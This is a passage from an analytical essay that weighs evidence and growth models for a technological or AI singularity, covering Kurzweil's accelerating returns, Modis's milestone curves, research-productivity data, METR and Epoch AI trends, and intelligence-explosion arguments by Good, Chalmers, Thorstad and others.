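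The comparison with phase transitions has a similar weakness. Physicists trust the theory because they have heated magnets past their critical temperature many times, but human history has happened only once. The best-known hyperbola, which gives the date 2026, was fitted to world population, which had stopped following it by the late 1990s. There is no reason to expect the formula to give the right year for something else, such as the progress of AI.

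Fitted dates also change as data accumulate. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They took this as a sign that the forecast was improving, but it may only show that a hyperbola fitted to a rising series tends to reach infinity soon after the last observation. An earlier fit to economic output put the singularity in 2005, and Bellina and colleagues regard its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

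### Why early data cannot settle the shape

After two years, the four curves in the table of values differ by about 2 per cent, well within the 7 per cent by which the 1960 formula typically missed its data. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster adjusts each one to fit the data. An exponential that grows by 11.8 per cent a year matches the hyperbola at the start and at year 2, and differs from it by at most 0.6 per cent in between. But by year 9 the exponential has reached 2.7 and the hyperbola 10.

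The ceiling of a logistic curve is just as hard to estimate from early data. Raising the ceiling in the example from 11 to 1,001, while keeping the same initial growth rate, changes the value at year 2 by about 0.2 per cent but makes the final level 91 times as high.

A longer record can rule out some growth curves. Two thousand years of population estimates showed clearly that the doubling time had been shrinking, so von Foerster and his colleagues could reject an exponential for that period. But no amount of earlier data can rule out a later slowdown. Kendiukhov's model has a similar problem, because growth is exponential until AI takes over the engineering, whatever happens afterwards. He therefore accepts that nobody can tell from the current trend which curve will follow.

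He suggests watching for an upward bend on a logarithmic chart, in case AI starts speeding up its own progress before it fully replaces human engineers. Such a bend would rule out a pure exponential, but it wouldn't establish a singularity, because a double exponential also bends upwards and never becomes infinite. Comparing the growth rate at different sizes is more informative, and the table does this for the same four curves.

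| Size | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 10% | 24% | 40% | 7% |

This test would have shown the change in population growth before the totals did. World population doubled from 3 billion to 6 billion between 1960 and the late 1990s. If it had followed von Foerster's hyperbola, its growth rate would also have doubled, from about 1.6 per cent a year to 3.2 per cent. By the late 1990s the rate was below 1.5 per cent.

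## What has been measured about the pace of technology

Writers on the singularity have used very different measures of growth. Eden lists computing speed per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy through a system, and milestones in the history of life and technology. Other people can check a computer's speed because it has units, but choosing milestones depends on someone's judgment of which events were important. Kurzweil used both kinds of evidence.

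### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil proposed that two feedbacks speed up technological progress. First, people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers, so progress grows exponentially. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. Kurzweil holds that a new method, or "paradigm", then takes over and overall growth continues.

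He wrote the law as a small model of computing:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

Here V is computing speed per unit of cost, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computing, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If spending stays the same, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, V follows a double exponential. Kurzweil's written solution contains a slip and simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises by only a fixed amount each year. Solving his equations correctly gives the double exponential he describes. The constants are the doubtful part, because they imply that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know.

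Kurzweil claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes of technical method, was doubling every decade. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if progress runs at twice that rate in the first decade and doubles each decade to reach 1,024 times in the tenth, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460.

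### The cost of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is a plot of how many instructions per second 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He chose the machines himself, calling them "famous". Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The growth continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

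In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus built a larger series from 253 devices. He set one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He found that performance had improved on that speed by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. That is about 41 to 46 doublings, so the uncertainty is large in absolute terms but small relative to the growth. The early figures measure only addition, because almost all commercial machines before the Second World War did nothing else. The later figures use changing sets of harder tasks, and the series leaves out the contribution of software and networks.

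Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. On a chart, a single break can look like the smooth upward bend of a double exponential. A double exponential has to keep speeding up, but if growth jumped once, when electronics replaced gears and relays, it could then have stayed at the new rate or slowed.

Hardware prices since 2000 do not fit the double exponential. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that between 2011 and 2017 the price of computation fell at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled every three to five years, no faster than in Kurzweil's figures for 1910 to 1950. The software developer Rik Blok, who tracked computer component prices for almost three decades, noted a "dramatic slowdown" in his data by 2021. His *Trends in Computing (2011)* describes the method. An earlier review, MIRI's *Exponential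 and non-exponential trends in information technology*, found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially.

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card at the time, the RTX 4090, cost $1,599, or a little over $900 in 2000 dollars. It performed about 8 × 10¹³ standard-precision operations per second, roughly a hundredth of the formula's figure. At the lower precision that AI programs can use, it reached about a fifteenth. Including the price of the rest of the computer would widen the gap.

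A defender of the law can reply that progress within one paradigm is slowing and another will take over. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* makes this case about graphics processors. It calculates that computing would become about 10 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 on an exponential trend, but closer to 1,000 times cheaper if the earlier acceleration resumed. The reply could be right, but unless its defenders specify how long a gap between paradigms may last, no slowdown can count as evidence against the law.

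### The milestone plot

Kurzweil plotted events from the longer history of life and technology, such as the first complex cells, the invention of writing and the printing press. Each point shows how long ago an event happened and how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, but only 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

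The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was drawing his trends through arbitrarily chosen points (Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*). Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that his trends became clearer with more points, and asked whether Lanier really thought a calculator from 1901 offered better value than a device from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, whose speed and price anyone can look up, but it does not help decide which historical events count as milestones.

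To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choices, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected these data, and he acknowledges their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Only twelve of the lists were independent. One list came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis added them, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. A biology professor had posted one list online as a class assignment. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Modis pooled 302 events and grouped them into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones.

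Everyone who compiled a list also looked back from roughly the same date. People know more about recent events and have had less time to forget the minor ones. Modis admitted that this alone could explain the pattern. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would know what either was in a thousand years.

The choice of axes makes the problem worse. Every gap on the plot ends with an event that has already happened, so a gap cannot be longer than the time since it began. An event from 100 years ago cannot have a 200-year gap after it. The gaps must therefore shrink toward the present, whichever year the compiler treats as the present.

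The table uses Modis's dates to redraw part of the plot as it would look from 1900. Each percentage is the gap as a share of the time between the milestone and the chosen present.

| Milestone | Years to the next one | Share, seen from 2000 | Share, seen from 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 50% | 51% |
| Democracy and city-states | 997 | 41% | 43% |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 63% | 67% |
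| Printing press | 316 | 59% | 72% |
| Steam engine | 123 | 55% | 100% |
| Electricity, cars and modern physics | 50 | 50% | Not yet past |

If 2000 is taken as the present, each gap between milestones is about half the time remaining until that year, so the line approaches zero in 2000. Taking 1900 as the present leaves most of the line looking the same, but it then approaches zero in 1900. The gaps after the last few milestones before 1900 are a larger share of the remaining time only because Modis's list contains nothing between the steam engine, which he dates to about 1777, and 1900. A compiler in 1900 would probably have added the first public steam railway (1825) and the telephone (1876). The steam engine's share would then be 39 per cent and the railway's 68 per cent, close to the usual range. The older milestones can't be used to tell which date is right, because 22 of the 28 are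 more than 2,400 years old and moving the present by a century changes their ages by about 4 per cent at most.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. But he went too far in claiming that any graph with two logarithmic axes puts a singularity at the present. If milestones had occurred once every hundred years, and people remembered them all equally well, every gap would be 100 years and the line would be flat. The sloping line does show that recorded milestones get closer together over time, but it does not show whether milestones really became more frequent or whether the records just make it look that way.

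Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before his book came out. The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil answered him by email, and about seven months later answered Kelly in the same way. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he called the extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic scale of time before the present cannot continue into the future. He wrote that the plot's only purpose was to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past.

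That reply deals with Drum's absurd result, but it also means that the plot cannot support a date. The plot also doesn't support a doubling of the paradigm-shift rate every decade, which would shorten the gaps about a thousandfold in a century. The last two gaps in Modis's list are 50 and 45 years. Kurzweil preferred a chart with an ordinary time axis, showing how long new communication technologies took to reach a quarter of Americans. The telephone, invented in 1876, took 35 years, and the web, which appeared in 1991, took seven. That is a fivefold speedup over 115 years, or a doubling about every 50 years, not every decade.

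### Modis's S-curve

Modis used the same milestones to argue that change is about to slow down. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap brings twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap. He then fitted an exponential curve and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to the change per milestone. The logistic fitted slightly better, though he called this a weak argument. The two curves' forecasts from 2000 differed far more than their fits to the data.

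| Future milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

If milestones followed the exponential, each gap would be about half as long as the one before, and infinitely many milestones would have arrived by 2023. About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones the exponential predicted up to 2018 had appeared. He thought a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology might be the milestone due around 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) again argues that society's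 complexity may be at its peak.

The exponential forecast failed, because milestones as important as the steam engine or the internet do not appear every few days. The logistic forecast did better, but AI arrived years before the predicted date, and Modis himself decides which events count as milestones. Someone who wanted more milestones could add the smartphone and gene editing, so the dates cannot settle which curve is right. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's series fits either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. Korotayev, who found simple mathematical regularities in such data, thinks the supposed singularity is more likely an inflection point, after which change slows.

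Modis (2011) also argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential in a real growth process is part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of single paradigms but replies that new ones have taken over at least four times in computing. Modis answers that a succession of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, with slow periods between the steps. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find.

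Kurzweil and Modis agree that a ceiling exists. Kurzweil calculates from physics that computing will not approach it this century, whereas Modis expects demand to fade long before then. Modis's estimates of ceilings have often been too low. He wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it later passed 90 per cent. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold from its level in about 2012, when his latest example had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's H100, a larger kind of chip released in 2022, has 80 billion.

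### Innovation per head

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) also counted important events and concluded that innovation had been declining since the nineteenth century. He took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. US patents per head peaked around 1915.

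At seven important innovations per billion people a year, the world went from about four a year in 1600, when it had about 550 million people, to about 45 in 2005, when it had 6.5 billion. Because population grows, total innovation can rise even while innovation per person falls. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, confuses the two measures when he says Huebner found a decline in the number of patents.

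Huebner's article started a debate in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Grinin singles out the exchange between Huebner and Modis in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*. John Smart, an advocate of accelerating change, replied in the same journal that much innovation now happens inside machines and software, where people who compile lists do not notice it. Historians may also need decades to recognise which recent inventions were important. This bias would make recent innovation look rarer, whereas fading memory of older inventions makes it look more common. Huebner and Modis both counted important events, but Huebner found a long decline and Modis found acceleration up to the 1990s, so lists of events are evidently a poor way to measure the pace of technology.

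Patent figures no longer support Huebner's argument that invention is slowing. The US patent office granted about 430 patents per million Americans in 1916 and about 1,080 in 2019. Foreign inventors received roughly half of the 2019 patents, but even without them the rate was higher than in 1916. This is only moderate evidence of faster invention, because companies now file many patents for legal protection and the law covers more kinds of invention, including software.

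### Research productivity

Economists have better evidence that progress takes more and more effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used a simple definition:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip had grown by about 35 per cent a year since the early 1970s, while the estimated number of researchers had grown 18-fold. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 7 per cent a year.

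Steady growth in output can hide a decline in research productivity. Suppose that 1,000 researchers were enough to produce growth of 35 per cent a year in 1971, and that the same growth took 18,000 in 2014. A chart of transistors per chip on a logarithmic scale would show a straight line throughout, but not the extra 17,000 researchers. At the productivity of 2014, 1,000 researchers would have produced growth of only about 2 per cent a year.

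The result depends on treating equal percentage gains as equal progress. That is the right measure for testing a singularity, because claims of exponential or faster growth are claims about percentage growth. If research productivity is instead measured by the number of transistors added, it rose greatly. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over those years, so the average researcher in 2014 was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors a year as one in 1971.

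The chip data are evidence against the constants in Kurzweil's model. If those values had stayed constant, an 18-fold increase in research effort should have made growth much faster, but it only kept growth steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found a similar decline in research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

### Measured trends in AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It doubled about every seven months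 over that period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly six to eight months.

The figures for single models are much less certain than the trend. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, or four doublings. The interval was this wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Horizons are also about a fifth as long when METR requires a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half. The tasks are tidier than most real work, since a computer has to be able to score most of them.

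The METR trend has accelerated. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from 50 minutes to about 2.7 hours in a year, less than half the low end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months. A few years of data are too little to tell whether this is a single shift to faster exponential growth, like the break Nordhaus found in computing, or part of a continuing acceleration.

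Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model uses the pattern of scores to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each AI system is, much as the Elo system estimates chess players' strength from their results. The index can therefore compare models that took different tests, and it can keep rising after older tests become too easy. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) reported that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

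The index supports METR's finding of a faster trend, but the two are not independent. They cover many of the same models, and both rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI companies train their models for that kind of task, so progress on other tasks may be slower.

The fastest recent rise in scores is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored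 79 per cent on the standard setup.

A test like this shows that models gained an ability quickly, but it is weak evidence of the long-term pace. Its designers looked for puzzles that existing models could not solve, so scores started near zero, and they cannot rise above 100 per cent. Scores from only two dates also cannot show whether the rise sped up. Models took longer to master the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, where the best score went from 3 per cent in May 2025 to about 96 per cent eighteen months later, but its puzzles were of a different kind.

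AI has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The rate varies widely between tasks. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. An average rate does not show whether prices are falling faster than before, and prices also reflect competition and companies' profit margins.

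This fall is far too fast to come mainly from cheaper hardware. At the rate AI Impacts found for 2011 to 2017, computing speed per dollar would rise only 15 to 26 per cent a year. Most of the fall must come from better algorithms, smaller models and more efficient use of chips. Kurzweil expected progress in AI to follow the price of computation, but AI became more capable and cheaper even though hardware had improved more slowly than he predicted.

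The AI trends, like Moore's law, have depended on rising inputs. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated the growth in computation used to train leading models. At that rate, the computation used per model increases about 100-fold in three years. METR's and Epoch's capability trends do not adjust for this increase, so they cannot show whether AI research is becoming more productive. A shortage of money, electricity or chips could slow the trends even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same pace.

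### From a series to a singularity

Extending the METR trend is simple arithmetic. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 14.5 hours. That would take about two and a half years at the recent rate, or four at the older one. The result would be a system that could complete half of a set of year-long software projects, and a forecaster needs several more premises to get from there to a singularity:

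- The trend continues well beyond the data, either because inputs keep growing or because research becomes more productive.
- The tests represent general ability, including work that nobody can easily score, such as choosing which scientific problems are worth pursuing.
- AI surpasses people at the research that drives technology, instead of levelling off near or below their ability.
- Better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.
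- The resulting technology spreads quickly enough to transform human life.

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil arrived at his date of 2045 by extrapolating hardware trends and guessing how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. Hardware alone does not supply the software for a mind. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that writing such software would probably require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, which he did not expect by 2045 (AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the steps). AI developers have since made great progress without that understanding, which weakens Allen's argument but not his point that faster hardware is not enough. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, similarly complains that people stretched an observation about the cost of making chips into claims about economics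 and social development.

The premise that AI will speed up research is the hardest to test with these series, because people still supplied much of the effort behind them. In the chip data, research effort had to grow by about 7 per cent a year just to keep chips improving at a constant percentage rate. If AI research becomes harder at a similar pace, automated researchers would have to add effort faster than that before progress accelerated.

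## The argument that AI will speed up its own improvement

People did most of the research behind the trends measured so far. Good's argument concerns what would happen if machines did it instead, and it has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
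4. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, and it also implies that the machine can improve on itself. If people could design the machine, a better designer should be able to design a better one, unless no better machine is possible. The fourth step needs more support, because improvements can continue forever without adding up to a large gain. Walsh gives the example of a system in which each gain is half the size of the last. If it starts at 100 on some scale of intelligence and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it will never reach 200. Good also left out the time each design would take. If each took twice as long as the one before, even large gains would soon arrive centuries apart.

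Chalmers set out a more careful version in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

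He added "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A treaty that halted AI research would therefore not refute the argument.

Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so engineers should eventually be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people would probably build AI by an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thought machine learning would probably be extendible, unlike having children, which creates human-level intelligence without parents knowing how to increase that intelligence.

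The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 100 generations, the latest machine would be nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as a person, if intelligence can be measured on a scale that makes such numbers meaningful. The thesis rules out the shrinking gains that Walsh describes, and much of the dispute is therefore about whether it is true.

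Chalmers's evidence for it was the example of the computer pioneer Alan Turing. He thought Turing's design ability was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing helped to create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also concerns Turing's talent for design, not his general intelligence. Some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer.

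Good and Chalmers argue from causes, so their arguments do not require technology to have accelerated in the past. In 1939 physicists found that a uranium nucleus releases more than two neutrons on average when it splits, and that each neutron could split another nucleus. They had no series of growing reactions to extrapolate, but they concluded that a chain reaction was possible. Nobody produced one until more than three years later. Similarly, AI progress could have been steady for a century and still speed up once AI systems took over the research. But the physicists had measured how many neutrons each split released. The equivalent for AI is how much further progress each improvement makes possible.

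### When each gain speeds up the next

Economists' models of research make this quantity precise. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by its efficiency, so that doubling A lets a company do the same work with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × A^(−b) × R^c

Here k is a constant, b measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and c measures how much extra effort helps. If b is 1, a team of fixed size progresses half as fast each time A doubles. If c is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work.

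While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k′ × A^(c − b)

where k′ is another constant. The growth rate rises as A rises if c is greater than b, or in other words if c/b exceeds 1. It falls if the ratio is below 1 and stays constant if the ratio is exactly 1. The table shows what happens when b is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

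| c | Time for each doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 of the last | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | Same as the last | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the last | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 10.1 years |

When c is 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity in less than four years. The ratio of c to b determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.6, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before.

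A ratio below 1 does not rule out very rapid progress either. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with many more AI systems could suddenly speed up research before any feedback begins. If research became ten times as fast, the slowest case in the table would take about one year instead of ten. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, therefore treats the initial speed-up and the returns to research as separate parameters in its model of a software explosion.

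### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate c/b from periods when software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew. For the pace to stay steady, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so the ratio equals the number of times output doubled for each doubling of effort. For computer chips, for example, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, so the ratio was about 5.

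For AI software the figures are lower and less certain. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) report that Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software run from 0.8 to 3.5. They also cite Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for kinds of progress besides efficiency and counts only researchers' thinking as the input. If b is 1, each doubling takes about one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about a sixth as long at the top.

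The range is wide partly because AI companies publish little about how many researchers they employ or what those people work on. The companies also bought far more computing power while hiring, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers. Even a precise figure would only describe human research on the past decade's software. Applying it to AI researchers assumes that later improvements will be about as hard to find relative to the effort available.

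### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. The table gives their estimates, including how far each loop could increase effective computing power before reaching physical limits. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Possible increase |
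|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training methods and data | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and ways of making them | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Build and run chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A further 10⁵-fold, or more with solar power from space |

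The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots even if nobody improves the design, and any improvement makes output more than double. The software loop lacks this advantage, but the authors expect it to start first because it needs no factories. If it proves too weak to cause an explosion, the other two still could later. The authors put the chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate at about 75 per cent, and the chance for all three at about 90 per cent.

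These percentages are the authors' judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The possible increases are also rough estimates. In the past, each thousandfold increase in effective computing power produced an improvement about as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, the software loop alone would allow about four more.

### Diminishing returns

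Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research. Even a small decline in returns would become large after many rounds of self-improvement.

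The returns model already includes this decline as b. In the pond analogy, an explosion would mean that each doubling of the total catch also doubled the number of anglers. The catch could then keep growing faster even as each angler caught less. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in chip researchers' productivity as evidence against a singularity, but the same data give a ratio of about 5, which would be more than enough for acceleration if better chips automatically supplied more chip researchers. They did not, because companies had to hire and pay people.

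Thorstad's doubt about sustained growth is harder to answer. A ratio measured over a few doublings may not hold for the next ten, and world population grew hyperbolically for centuries before that pattern ended. He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and the estimates for software fall far short of that. His doubt matters more the larger the predicted explosion is. Raising software efficiency to the physical limit requires the ratio to stay high for about 43 doublings, while a thousandfold increase takes only ten and might still transform AI research.

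He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Researchers found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, he adds, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept.

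*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, shows that the chess result depends on the scale used, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. The returns model avoids this problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. But Ord points out that the model then describes a "labour explosion", in which companies can run more and more AI workers, and leaves out whether those workers become more intelligent. That omission matters because a million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have an idea that a better researcher would.

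### Limits to intelligence

Walsh thinks one of the best arguments against a singularity is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. When he wrote in 2016, deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had greatly improved speech recognition, but people, not the resulting systems, had made the improvements to deep learning. He adds that people find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

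This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but AI systems now write training code and run experiments to improve other AI systems. In 2022, an AI system found faster ways to multiply matrices, which makes up most of the computation in running a neural network. Walsh's distinction still matters, because a system that is good at improving training code may be poor at thinking of a new approach to learning.

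Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. It is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and advocates often do not specify whether a machine must surpass an average person or the cleverest one. In the returns model, the tipping point comes when AI can replace the people who do AI research, because feedback then becomes strong. Human intelligence matters in this model because those researchers are human, but a machine could do their jobs without having every human ability, such as writing a good novel.

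He also doubts that the limits of intelligence must lie far above the human level. Physical laws constrain every machine, no algorithm can solve some problems, and other problems take so many steps that even exponentially faster computers would make little difference. Ord adds two possible lower limits, since training data may lack the practical knowledge that people never write down, and neural networks may fall well short of the best possible software.

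The laws of physics and mathematics limit people too, so they do not show that AI must stop near the human level. Computer scientists have proved that perfect play at chess becomes intractable as the board gets larger, yet programs beat every human on the ordinary board without playing perfectly. Limits in data are a more serious problem, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with answers that a computer can check. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not help with work that nobody knows how to score.

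### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. In a software explosion, the number of these AI researchers grows much faster than the stock of chips, so each has less computing power for experiments. Thorstad gives the general rule for such bottlenecks: if engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

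How much a shortage of chips would slow AI research depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Researchers could plan more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs early. If these substitutes work well, the shortage only weakens the feedback from better AI to faster research, but it eventually stops that feedback if a discovery always requires a certain amount of computing power.

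*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to answer its title question with data from four leading AI companies, but the result depended on the model used. In one version, researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the AI models that researchers need to experiment on, each was of little use without the other. The past data were therefore consistent with both a software explosion and an early halt.

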